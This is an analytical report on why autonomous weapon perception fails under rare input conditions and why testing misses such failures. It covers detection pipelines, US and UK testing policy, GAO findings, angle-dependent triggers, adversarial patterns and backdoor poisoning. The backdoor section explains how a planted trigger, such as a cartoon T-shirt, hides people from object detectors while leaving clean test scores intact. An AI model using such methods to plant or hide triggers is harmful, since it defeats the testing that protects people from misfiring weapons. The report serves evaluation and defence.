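# Failures of autonomous military systems under rare input conditions, and why testing misses them

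## How autonomous weapons perceive targets and what they must pass before use

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person activates it, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. This is close to the US military's definition, and it covers machines from a ship's gun that fires on incoming missiles to a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike. Older systems mostly run on rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as rules about the speed and heading of a radar contact. Newer ones increasingly rely on neural networks, which learn from labelled pictures what a tank or a truck looks like, so there is no written rule for "truck" that a reviewer could read.

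A rare-condition failure is a wrong output that occurs only when the input meets a condition seldom met in testing. An autonomous weapon can therefore do well in thousands of trials and still have such a failure. For example, a marking on a vehicle's roof that the camera can read only from a narrow angle might cause the system to mislabel the vehicle. The feature of the scene that causes the failure is called the trigger, whether or not anyone planned it. Much of the published evidence on these failures concerns civilian vision models and driverless cars, since armed forces publish little about how their own models fail.

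### One camera frame, from lens to decision

A small armed drone searching for military trucks might have a camera with a 40-degree field of view that produces frames 1,920 pixels wide. (These numbers are illustrative and describe no fielded system.) At a distance of one kilometre, each frame spans about 730 metres of ground, so one pixel covers 38 centimetres. A seven-metre truck is then about 18 pixels long, and a half-metre marking on its roof is little more than one pixel. Many designs also shrink the frame before processing it. At 640 pixels wide, the truck is only six pixels long, and the marking is smaller than a pixel and blends into its surroundings.

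At 200 metres, the truck is about 30 pixels long and the marking about two, even in the shrunken frame. In the full frame, the marking is nearly seven pixels long. From an elevation of 10 degrees, a flat marking appears at only 17 per cent of its true depth (the sine of 10 degrees), so a drone that comes in low may never resolve it, while one that comes in steeply will. A trigger can therefore be missing from most of the frames in a flight and appear only in the last few seconds.

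The frame goes next to the object detector, the model that finds and labels objects in an image. It outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "truck" or "bus", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A pruning step removes duplicate boxes around the same object. The system then removes boxes that score below the confidence threshold, a cut-off that the developers choose. If the cut-off is 0.5, a truck that scores 0.62 stays on the list, but the same truck is removed if camouflage netting lowers its score to 0.41. Lowering the cut-off reduces missed objects but increases false detections.

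Neural networks can give high scores to wrong answers, so the score is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the label is right. A bus that scores 0.95 as a "truck" passes any sensible threshold. The threshold removes only low-scoring errors, and a trigger may well produce a high-scoring one.

A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where the truck from the last frame should be in this one and matches the nearest box to that prediction. Designers often require several matches before the software confirms a track, say three in five frames. If the object detector gives some output in a fraction *p* of frames, and the frames are independent of each other, the chance of confirmation is

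P = 10*p*³(1−*p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1−*p*) + *p*⁵.

If the object detector finds a real truck in 80 per cent of frames, the tracker's rule confirms it 94 per cent of the time. If the detector labels a shadow "truck" in 5 per cent of frames, the rule confirms that false track about 0.1 per cent of the time. The rule filters out such brief errors very well, but only if errors in different frames are independent. A marking that stays in view produces the same wrong label in frame after frame. If it does so in 90 per cent of frames, the rule confirms the false track more than 99 per cent of the time.

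The last step is the decision to engage. Software checks the confirmed track against the terms of the mission, such as whether its label is on the list of permitted targets, whether its position is inside the permitted area, and whether any person or protected object is too close. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator has already chosen the target, but an autonomous weapon attacks any track that passes every check unless a supervisor stops it. The supervisor may be looking at the same boxes and labels that the software used.

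The effect of a perception error depends on which of these checks it reaches. If the object detector misses the truck, no track forms and the drone flies on, wasting the sortie. If the detector on a gun defending a base misses an incoming drone, people may die. Missing a bystander is worse than missing a truck, because the proximity check passes when the software has no record of anyone there. A false detection can send a munition into a rock pile and hit whoever is near it. Mislabelling causes harm when the software checks the list of permitted targets. If a bus is labelled "truck", the drone is allowed to attack it. An enemy would most like to cause the opposite error, in which an armoured vehicle is labelled "ambulance" and the drone does not attack it.

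Maven has been the US military's flagship AI project since 2017. It automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, Congress's audit agency) published on 14 October 2026. Maven is not a weapon, but its output is used in decisions about what to strike, sometimes very quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites press reports that US Central Command used a commercial language model through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

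### Training data, kinds of test and the operating envelope

An object detector gets its abilities from training data, which are images in which people have drawn and labelled the boxes. Training adjusts the network's parameters, often many millions of them, until its boxes agree with the human ones. The developers hold back some of the images and score the finished model on them. These are the held-out test data, and the headline figure they yield is clean accuracy, the share of correct outputs on inputs without the trigger. (In practice nobody sorts the images by trigger, because nobody knows what the triggers are. A trigger that is rare enough makes no visible difference to the figure.)

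Testing on held-out data measures only how well the model does on pictures like those it learned from. If a team collected all its images over two summers at one desert range, a score of 98 per cent describes the model's performance only in summer at that range. The test distribution (how often each condition occurs in testing) can differ from the use distribution (how often it occurs in operation).

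Tests of the whole system come in two main kinds. In developmental testing, the contractor and the programme office check the system against its specification in laboratories, in simulation and on instrumented ranges. They control the conditions and can repeat a run many times. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a production-like system under conditions meant to resemble combat, with other people playing the enemy. In the United States an organisation separate from the developer runs operational testing, and for major programmes federal law bars full-rate production until an initial round is complete. Operational tests are more realistic than developmental ones but fewer, since every sortie takes range time and troops and sometimes uses up a munition. Both kinds can miss a rare condition, because engineers may not think to include it in developmental tests and it may not happen to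 occur during operational ones.

All this testing supports approval for use within an operating envelope, the stated conditions in which a system may be used. Engineers who build driverless cars call it the operational design domain. For the truck-hunting drone, the envelope might be daylight, visibility above five kilometres, altitude between 100 and 400 metres, no snow cover, and military trucks of six listed types.

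If a unit flies the drone in a blizzard and it attacks a barn, the failure is serious, but it happened outside the documented operating envelope. The failures that matter most for this report happen inside the envelope. For example, the drone might misidentify a listed truck in good daylight, at an altitude of 250 metres, because of something about the roof. The envelope specifies only a few variables, and they don't include the roof's features. Coverage, meaning how much of the space inside the envelope the tests include, is therefore a difficult question.

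### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems" (2023). It applies to the design, acquisition, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically, and covers both lethal and non-lethal force.

Under the directive, a system's hardware and software must first go through verification and validation. Verification checks whether the engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks whether what it describes is fit for its purpose. Realistic developmental and operational tests must then show that the weapon works as expected in realistic settings against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and that it is robust enough to keep the probability and consequences of failure low. The Department of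 War (the Pentagon's name since September 2025) summarizes the directive as requiring, among other things, that a weapon has shown appropriate performance and reliability "under realistic conditions".

Some weapons must also pass a review by a few of the department's most senior civilian and military officials, once before formal development starts and again before fielding. Several classes are exempt, including many semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

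Of these requirements, retesting bears most directly on learned models. If a system changes after passing its initial operational test, it must go through verification and testing again. The software undergoes regression tests, which rerun earlier checks to see whether an update has broken something that used to work, and new or altered operating states need their own tests.

Most of these requirements would catch a weapon that performs poorly in general, but they are less suited to catching rare-condition failures. The directive does not specify a number of trials, a tolerable failure rate or the conditions that would make a test "realistic", so two programmes could satisfy it with very different amounts of evidence. Regression tests cover conditions that somebody has already thought of, but retraining a network can change its output on any image, including images unlike anything in the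 test library. An updated object detector could therefore pass every old test and still have a fault that the previous version lacked. The term "operating state" comes from software with a list of modes, such as searching, tracking and engaging. Retraining may leave every mode in place while changing what the system classifies as a truck, so how much new testing it requires is open to interpretation.

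It is not fully settled which version of the directive is in force in late 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the directive to November 2012 and its latest update to January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the secretary on 5 June 2026 to issue a new version within 90 days and review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and the deadline passed on 3 September. No replacement has been confirmed, and the 2023 text remains the latest version whose contents are publicly established.

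A week after the order to revise the directive, Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to the secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or "compresses" testing and evaluation. Congress was also drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* compares a detailed Senate text with a shorter House one, which tells the Pentagon to update the directive but leaves it more discretion over how. The article describes final passage of the new rules as uncertain.

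Britain's Ministry of Defence set out five principles for all military AI, including weapons, in a 2022 policy statement called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and turned them into binding internal direction in November 2024 with JSP 936. Under the reliability principle, a system must perform as expected within stated limits, and the ministry must keep reviewing and testing those limits, especially when the system learns or moves to a new context. Retesting in a new context is useful because the move changes the use distribution even if the software stays the same. The American directive is stronger in another way, because it requires specified officials to approve particular weapons, but neither framework sets an acceptable failure rate.

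### Testing as a "blocker"

The US requirements are demanding on paper, if vague, but in 2026 the department's leadership gave them less weight. In its AI strategy of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate, alongside obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. Pete Hegseth, the secretary who signed the strategy, also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. At the launch, he said the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation "as operational risks", Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

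On a plain reading, the board can waive the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy, but it cannot waive the operational test that statute requires for major programmes. The unclassified strategy never mentions the directive, and public accounts of the board describe its power to waive requirements, not any actual waiver. The strategy also requires the newest AI models to reach users within 30 days of public release. That clause concerns large commercial models, not software such as a drone's object detector, so it does not set a 30-day limit on testing weapons.

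The department has a real argument here. In the strategy Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and there are cases where that is easy to believe. A base without a working defence against drones is exposed every night that an approval sits on somebody's desk. On 28 September he signed a memo about exactly this problem. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must now weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Approvers are to issue interim or conditional approvals when testing points to low or manageable risk, and they must make use of test results that another service or agency has already accepted. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. (Hegseth has since issued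 a corrected copy of the department's counter-drone guidance, apparently this memo, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on 10 November.)

Another month of testing is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent exceeds the harm the delay causes. An extra month of flying will probably expose an ordinary fault, such as one that appears in one of every fifty trials. But more flying of the same kind barely changes the odds of finding a failure that occurs only under rare conditions, so the delay achieves very little. To that extent, the department is right that repetition is a poor use of time. However, the same reasoning counts against some of the memo's shortcuts. Approvers will see "Testing points to low risk" both when a system is sound and when it has a flaw that the tests never triggered. If several services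 rely on one set of results, none of them will have tested for whatever that set left out.

Kane and Chaudhry agree with the department that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they argue that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now fields so quickly. They expect operators to stop trusting a model whose failure modes nobody has mapped, and to start bypassing it. They add that NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars without naming an office to do the work or directing money to it. The department also missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects, so the promised evidence that the faster route works had not appeared when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August.

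### What GAO found

GAO's report is a rare account of how individual projects handle these questions. The department knew of 378 uses of AI in February 2026, a count its officials thought was probably too low. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, GAO surveyed ten components of the department and asked each about one project. The ten projects included systems for identifying targets and processing surveillance. GAO assessed them against the department's six "Responsible AI" tenets of 2021, which include verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told reporters that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

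Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The four who had identified none could be the more worrying group, since an assessment is meant to find risks, though some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the result. Seven officials expected continuous monitoring of their system's outputs after fielding, but the other three did not know whether there would be any, which is harder to excuse. A trigger too rare to turn up in tests will first appear in operation, and without monitoring a wrong output may leave no record that anyone examines. Four officials also said that no requirements for their project matched the tenets.

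GAO warned that the ten projects cannot represent the whole department, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) notes. The survey ran from June to August 2025, months before the January strategy, so it describes the habits already in place when the push for speed began and cannot show how the strategy affected testing.

GAO found that the division responsible for putting the tenets into practice had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO recommended that the department fix the staffing and give its working council on the subject a charter.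 The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

Responsibility for testing is also changing. On 30 September Hegseth ordered work towards a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a central office for unmanned systems handles technology development and developmental testing, while a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment. This arrangement could help engineers fix the problems soldiers report sooner, but the people who judge whether a system is ready would belong to the organisation waiting to deploy it.

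## What makes an input condition rare

An input condition is rare under a stated distribution of inputs *D* if P_D(*C*) is small, where *C* is the set of inputs that meet the condition. How small it has to be depends on the number of trials, since a condition with a probability of one in a thousand per flight will still occur about a thousand times in a million flights. In a test, the people running it choose the site, season, targets and flight paths, and those choices determine which conditions are common and which are rare.

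A claim that a condition is rare has to specify the distribution, because the same condition can be rare in tests and common in use. Suppose the truck-hunting drone is tested at a desert range, where one flight in 200 encounters a truck with a wet roof, and then used in a rainy region, where one truck in four has a wet roof. If the object detector mislabels half of all trucks with wet roofs, the error affects 0.25 per cent of test flights and 12.5 per cent of real ones. The software is the same in both places, and a wet roof is within the operating envelope.

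### Unfamiliar, difficult and unlisted conditions

Rarity refers to how seldom a condition occurs, and it is easily confused with three other properties. A condition is unfamiliar if the training data contain no examples of it. It is difficult if it often causes the model to give wrong outputs. It is unlisted if it appears in neither the operating envelope nor the test plan. Common conditions can also be difficult or unlisted. For example, dusk is difficult for many cameras but occurs every day, and the colour of a truck's roof is probably unlisted even though it is present whenever a truck is.

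Unfamiliar conditions are not always difficult either. Cooper, Harari and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations*, trained networks to tell 50 objects apart, for example 50 models of aeroplane. They showed the networks some objects in every orientation and the others in only a narrow range, then tested the second group in the orientations left out of training. The networks could recognise an object in a new orientation if the image looked roughly like a familiar view rotated clockwise or anticlockwise, and they got better at this as the number of objects seen in every orientation grew. They did not generalise in this way to other new orientations.

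When a drone looks straight down, a change in a truck's heading rotates the truck in the image, while a change in the camera's elevation angle brings different surfaces into view. If the finding carries over to aerial images, a training set with no steep views is a bigger concern than one with no trucks facing north-east.

A condition can also be rare in tests even though the model learned it well in training. This happens when an attacker creates a backdoor (a deliberate link from a trigger to a wrong output) by adding examples of the trigger to the training data.

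### The geometry of a narrow angle

Viewing direction is one of the easier conditions to put a number on. Imagine a dome over the truck, with each point on the dome standing for a direction from which a camera could look at it. A camera can read a certain marking on the roof only if it is within 2 degrees of one particular line. Those directions form a cone, which cuts a small round cap out of the dome. If the dome has a radius of 1, a cap of half-angle θ has an area of 2π(1 − cos θ) and the whole dome has an area of 2π. The cone's share of all the directions above the ground is therefore

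1 − cos θ.

For θ = 2° this is 0.00061, or 0.061 per cent, which is about one direction in 1,640.

Now suppose that the failure also needs a low sun, which one case in four has, and close range, which one case in five has. Then

p = 0.00061 × 1/4 × 1/5 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. This is the running example for the rest of the report. A "case" here means one look at one truck, from one direction, at one distance and in one state of the light. None of the three requirements is exotic, and a pilot would not think of a low sun or close range as unusual at all. Most of the rarity comes from the angle, and the share grows roughly with the square of the angle, so small changes in the cone matter a good deal.

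| Half-angle of the cone | Share of the upper hemisphere | With low sun and close range |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.015% | 0.8 in 100,000 |
| 2° | 0.061% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 5° | 0.38% | 19 in 100,000 |
| 10° | 1.5% | 76 in 100,000 |
| 30° | 13% | 670 in 100,000 |

These figures depend on two assumptions that will not hold in real flights. The first is that every direction is equally likely. Suppose the drone always views its target from an elevation between 43 and 47 degrees, from any compass bearing, and the cone points into the middle of that band. The cone then fills 1.2 per cent of the directions the drone uses, about twenty times the original share. If the drone always approaches at 20 degrees, the cone fills none of them. A test team could easily use one of these approaches and a combat unit the other.

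The second assumption is that the three requirements are independent. If the drones use that direction only in the early morning, the sun is low for every look from inside the cone. The factor of 1/4 becomes 1, and *p* rises to 12 in 100,000.

How rare the condition is also depends on whether one counts individual looks or whole flights. At a distance of 200 metres the cone is 14 metres wide. A drone that crosses the middle of it at 20 metres per second is inside for 0.7 seconds, or 21 frames at 30 frames per second. That is a tiny part of a long flight but more than enough for a tracker that requires three matches in five frames. A drone that circles the truck at the right elevation passes through the cone on every lap, however small the cone's share of the dome.

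### Why appearance changes with angle

Glint is the most abrupt of the ordinary causes. A flat pane of glass reflects sunlight like a mirror, at the same angle at which it arrives. The sun's disc is about half a degree across, so the reflection from a perfectly flat pane spreads over only about half a degree, or one direction in 90,000. A camera inside that beam records a patch of saturated pixels, while one just outside it records ordinary glass. Real panels are slightly bent, which widens the beam. A panel that bends by a little under 2 degrees from edge to edge produces a cone about as wide as the one in the running example. This wider beam moves with the sun, by up to 15 degrees an hour, so it can sweep past a stationary camera in roughly a quarter of an hour.

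Retroreflection makes road signs and safety vests shine in headlights. Small beads or prisms in the material send light back towards its source, almost regardless of the angle at which it arrives. The material therefore looks bright from many directions to a camera mounted beside a lamp. In daylight the source is the sun, so the material looks bright only to a camera close to the line between the sun and the object. A drone is in that position only when its shadow falls near the truck.

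Occlusion and foreshortening act over wider angles. If a truck's cargo bed is 2.4 metres wide and has sides 0.6 metres high, a camera facing the middle of one side sees none of the floor from an elevation below 14 degrees, and more of it as the camera climbs higher. Foreshortening decreases quickly over the same range, and a flat roof's apparent depth doubles between 10 and 20 degrees. Neither effect produces a 2-degree cone by itself, but because of them, a steep view and a shallow view of the same truck can have few visible features in common.

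### CLOAK and ComplicitSplat

Two studies from one research group, based mainly at Georgia Tech, have examined objects designed to look different from different directions. Both use 3D Gaussian splatting, which turns a set of photographs into a cloud of small translucent blobs that software can render from any angle. Each blob's colour can vary with the viewing direction so that shiny surfaces look right.

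In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called CLOAK on a digital car, which they rendered from 210 camera angles spread over a hemisphere. The car looked normal from 110 angles, had the texture of a road from 80 overhead angles, and displayed a stop sign from 20 angles directly behind it. YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, found the car in 80 of the 110 normal views but missed it in 78 of the 80 overhead views. If the researchers had altered only the overhead views, someone walking around the car at ground level would have seen nothing odd.

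The attack may not have caused all 78 misses. The follow-up study, *ComplicitSplat* (Hull, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also measured how well six object detectors found an unaltered car from above. Together they found it in only 52.8 per cent of views, and YOLOv8 had the lowest precision score of the six. These models seem to have difficulty with cars seen from above even without tampering.

ComplicitSplat allows for this by counting only the views in which an object detector finds the unaltered object. When the car looked like grass from above, the attack succeeded in 65 per cent of those views, and when it looked like road, in 51 per cent. A stop sign altered to look like a clock defeated the models in 59 per cent of views, and one altered to look like a football in 40 per cent. These figures are averages, and success rates for individual models ranged from 11 to 100 per cent. Two published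 defences recovered, on average, only 6.1 and 2.5 per cent of the lost detections.

Neither study shows that a real vehicle could do this. Some of the ComplicitSplat scenes began as scans of physical objects, but the researchers altered the digital copies and left printed objects to future work. The altered regions are also broad. If CLOAK's cameras were evenly spaced, its 80 overhead views would fill a cone with a half-angle of about 52 degrees, more than 600 times the area of the 2-degree cone. The technique favours broad regions because a blob's colour changes smoothly with direction, so an alteration tends to spread to neighbouring views. Any test plan with a few overhead views would probably find CLOAK's car.

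The more immediate concern is simulation. Developers use such scenes to generate training images and test perception, and they often download the scene files without the photographs used to build them. If someone had tampered with a file, a team could train its object detector on false views of a truck, or record failures in simulation that no real truck would cause. The team would notice only if it looked at the truck from the altered side.

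### Unusual poses

Researchers have much more evidence about a simpler case, in which the object is ordinary and only its orientation is unusual. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found around traffic, such as school buses and fire engines, in random positions and orientations. Inception-v3, a standard image classifier of the time, correctly labelled a median of 3 per cent of the poses. Turning an object as little as 8 to 10 degrees from a correctly labelled view could cause an error. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different images, also failed on 75.5 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong.

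The 3 per cent figure comes from rotations that Alcorn and colleagues drew uniformly, so an upside-down fire engine counted for as much as an upright one. Many of the objects were also far from the camera. On 36 everyday views of each object, the same network was right 83 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, but the everyday views are much closer to what a car meets on a road. Alcorn and colleagues also point out that a bus can overturn, and that a driverless car still has to deal with it.

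Later networks did better, though the gap remained. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 of them on 17 objects, including a tank, a jeep and a cannon. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 per cent when the objects were no longer upright, averaging 29.5 per cent. The networks trained on very large sets of images generally held up best. Turning an object by 90 degrees so that a different side faced the camera reduced accuracy the most, and the best network labelled a tank in such a pose as a shield.

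A view of a tank from directly above is rare in ordinary photographs but common in drone images. A developer who starts from a network trained on ordinary photographs therefore has to use aerial images to correct the mismatch between training and use.

Abbas and Deny also combined conditions, rotating objects about three axes and resizing them. Accuracy then fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 per cent. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the combined accuracy well. A network that is right 80 per cent of the time on each would therefore be expected to be right 64 per cent of the time on objects that are both rotated and resized. Each added condition makes the combination rarer and the model's errors on it more frequent, which is a problem for testers.

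Accuracy fell less on real photographs. In footage people filmed while walking around household and street objects, it was on average only 5.2 per cent lower than on ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object, and four networks trained on very large datasets showed almost no drop. Abbas and Deny suggest that people who walk around an object do not film it from every unusual angle. That seems right, so the smaller drop is weak evidence of how networks would perform on steep aerial views.

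Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same two-choice questions, such as whether a picture showed a stretcher or a matchstick. On rotated objects, people with unlimited time took about two seconds and were right 98.9 per cent of the time. Five vision-only networks averaged 67.1 per cent, where guessing would give 50. People who saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds did hardly better, at 69.8 per cent. Models that handle both images and text ranged from 45.8 per cent for Claude 3 Opus to 97.7 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

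The researchers chose nearly half of the rotated pictures because another network had failed on them, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the networks. On the remaining rotated pictures, the five networks averaged 80 per cent, still well below the people's score. A supervisor with two seconds to view a clear picture could therefore catch errors of this kind, but one who gets only a glimpse probably could not.

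The models in that comparison are now old, and newer results suggest that models have become less sensitive to viewpoint but are still affected by it. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models had to judge from an image how far a task had progressed. When the camera's viewpoint changed, GPT-5's error score rose from 14.6 to 20.5, while its score for putting the stages in order stayed at 89.4. The ordering score of a small model trained for the task fell from 84.0 to 67.8. In *G³VLA* (2026), a robot control model completed 86.1 per cent of its tasks from the 16 camera positions used in training and 80.6 per cent from eight new ones. A version with built-in knowledge of 3D geometry completed 89.1 and 87.0 per cent.

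Neither of these 2026 studies is about recognising objects, and a small drone is unlikely to carry a model as large as GPT-5. A more basic limit is that all these experiments average over many viewpoints, so a model could do very well on them and still fail throughout a 2-degree cone.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

The definition also applies to machines that have learned nothing from data. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow, as Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, recount. The Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then reported four more. Petrov judged the warnings false, partly because five missiles seemed far too few for a first strike and partly because radar showed nothing. According to Shipler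 (2022), an investigation later found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the warnings. (How close the alarm came to starting a war is disputed, since Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate.)

Reflected sunlight was a known source of false alarms, and the orbits of the Oko satellites made them less likely. At the highest point of its orbit, each satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space instead of bright cloud. Forden and colleagues believe that the sensors also had filters for narrow infrared bands in which the earth looks dark. In exchange, the designers accepted a delay in detection, because a satellite could not see a missile until it had climbed above the lower atmosphere. Even so, Forden and colleagues write that the success of this geometry was "not guaranteed".

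The system failed because of an alignment of sun, cloud and satellite that was rare only when averaged over time. The positions of the sun and the satellite depend on the date and time, so only the clouds vary by chance. The probability that all three line up at a given moment may be tiny over a whole year, but it could be many times higher on a night when the sun and the satellite are already in place. The false warnings also came in a cluster, as one would expect when the cause stays in view, so the second to fifth reports did not independently confirm the first.

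The Soviet Union later added satellites in geostationary orbit, which watched the same missile fields from a different position. Forden and colleagues think the risk of false alarms may have been part of the reason, since reflected sunlight is much less likely to fool satellites in two places at once. Likewise, if two distant cameras look at the truck from directions 30 degrees apart, at most one can be inside the 2-degree cone.

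## Accidental flaws, deceptive patterns and planted triggers

Clouds caused the false alarm of 1983 by accident, but people can also cause failures of this kind deliberately. An opponent who has studied a finished model can design a pattern that fools it. Someone with access to the training data or the training process can build in a weakness before the model is finished. The wrong output may look the same in all three cases, but they differ in who knows about the trigger and who decides when it appears. Both differences affect how likely a test is to encounter the trigger.

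| Origin of the failure | When it arises | Who knows the trigger | Who controls when it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (a natural vulnerability) | In ordinary training | Nobody, until someone discovers it | Chance, until someone discovers it |
| Adversarial pattern | After training, when someone designs the pattern | The designer | Whoever displays the pattern |
| Backdoor | During training or supply | Whoever planted it, and anyone they told | Mostly the planter, though a common object can also turn up by chance |

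### What a model can learn by accident

A neural network uses anything in its training images that helps it predict the labels, including things that merely happen to accompany the object. If the cows in those images always stand on grass, the network may come to rely on the grass. The example comes from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Relying on the grass is a shortcut that works well until a cow appears somewhere else.

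The best-known military example is an old story about a network that seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees. In the usual version, its developers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy photographs from sunny ones. The story is unverified, so it should not count as evidence that this happened.

Reese and colleagues describe a more useful, explicitly hypothetical case. A model that sorts aerial images by type of site may learn to associate football pitches with schools, because few of the military bases in its training images have one. It will then tend to label a base with a pitch as a school. This starts as an accidental error, but an opponent who notices it can build a pitch on a base to disguise it, so that the trigger appears by design rather than by chance.

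They also looked for such weaknesses in a working model. They took a network trained on a collection of more than a million satellite images, covering about 60 kinds of site, which labelled 67 per cent of images correctly. Then they asked whether its errors on one kind of site depended on things that should not matter, such as the hour. For two groups of *n* and *n′* images, with error rates *p* and *p′*, they computed

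S = (*p* − *p′*) / √( *p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n* + 1/*n′*) ),

where *p̄* is the error rate of the two groups together. If the hour made no difference, S would seldom fall outside the range from −2 to 2. For military facilities it reached −14.3 when they compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with all the others. It reached −15.5 for a band of map zones between 30 and 60 degrees east, where the network made fewer errors.

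A score of that size shows that a difference exists, but it is a poor measure of how large the difference is, because it also depends on the number of images. With 10,000 images in each group, error rates of 30 and 40 per cent give a score of about 15, while with 100 images in each group the same rates give only 1.5. The team also tried many time windows and kept the highest scores, which exaggerates them somewhat. The two results may be the same effect. Many imaging satellites pass overhead at about the same local time every morning, so if the hours are in universal time, "8 to 9 o'clock" corresponds to a band of longitudes that overlaps the one in the other result. The network may do better in some regions than in others. That would still be a natural vulnerability, and a test team working in a single region would miss it.

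### Patterns designed against a finished model

An adversarial pattern exploits a model that someone else has built. Its designer adjusts the pattern against a copy of the model, or a similar one, until the output is wrong. The weapon itself is unchanged, so a search of the supply chain for tampering would not reveal the attack. FlyTrap, an attack on drones that automatically follow a person, used a printed umbrella to draw real drones much closer than they should have come. Those drones were not weapons, but a loitering munition also has to keep a moving object in view and judge its distance.

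Designers of adversarial patterns have limited freedom, because a pattern has to suit whatever the model happens to respond to. The pattern often looks odd to people, and movement, creases or a change of angle can stop it working. *Dangerous Cloak* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) collects results from earlier studies that tried to hide people from YOLOv2, an object detector from 2016. A patch printed on cardboard succeeded 17 to 19 per cent of the time, and one printed on a T-shirt succeeded 64 per cent of the time indoors and 47 per cent outdoors. In the paper's own tests, a T-shirt that triggered a backdoor succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of frames against two later versions of YOLO. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because the studies used different footage and different models.

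### How a backdoor leaves clean accuracy intact

An attacker who plants a backdoor can choose almost any object as the trigger, because the model learns to respond to it. In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same study, the trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on it, bought online for about $3.50. Object detectors with the backdoor did not draw a box around anyone wearing it, but they still detected people wearing the same shirt in red or black.

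Training adjusts a network to reduce its total error over all the examples it is given. If a few of those examples pair the trigger with a wrong output, the network can reduce its error on them without giving up anything on the rest, because the two sets of images look different and the network has plenty of parameters. A test then measures

A = (1 − *q*)A₀ + *q*A₁,

where *q* is the share of test images that contain the trigger, A₀ is clean accuracy and A₁ is accuracy on images with the trigger. If no test image contains the trigger, *q* is zero and A₁ drops out completely. If one image in 10,000 contains it and the model gets every such image wrong, a score of 98 per cent falls to 97.99.

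The T-shirt backdoor had just as little measured effect on clean performance. Ma and colleagues used mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately an object detector finds and labels objects. YOLOv3 scored 86.2 without the backdoor and 86.1 with it. CenterNet scored 76.5 both times, and YOLOv4 scored slightly higher with the backdoor, probably because of the extra training.

Other backdoors do more damage. In experiments in *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), the object detector DINO fell from 50.4 to 44.4 on the same kind of score, and an older attack cut another model from 37.0 to 20.4. The larger drop would alarm any buyer, but the smaller one might not, because a buyer who has never seen the clean version of DINO can't know that it should have scored about 50.

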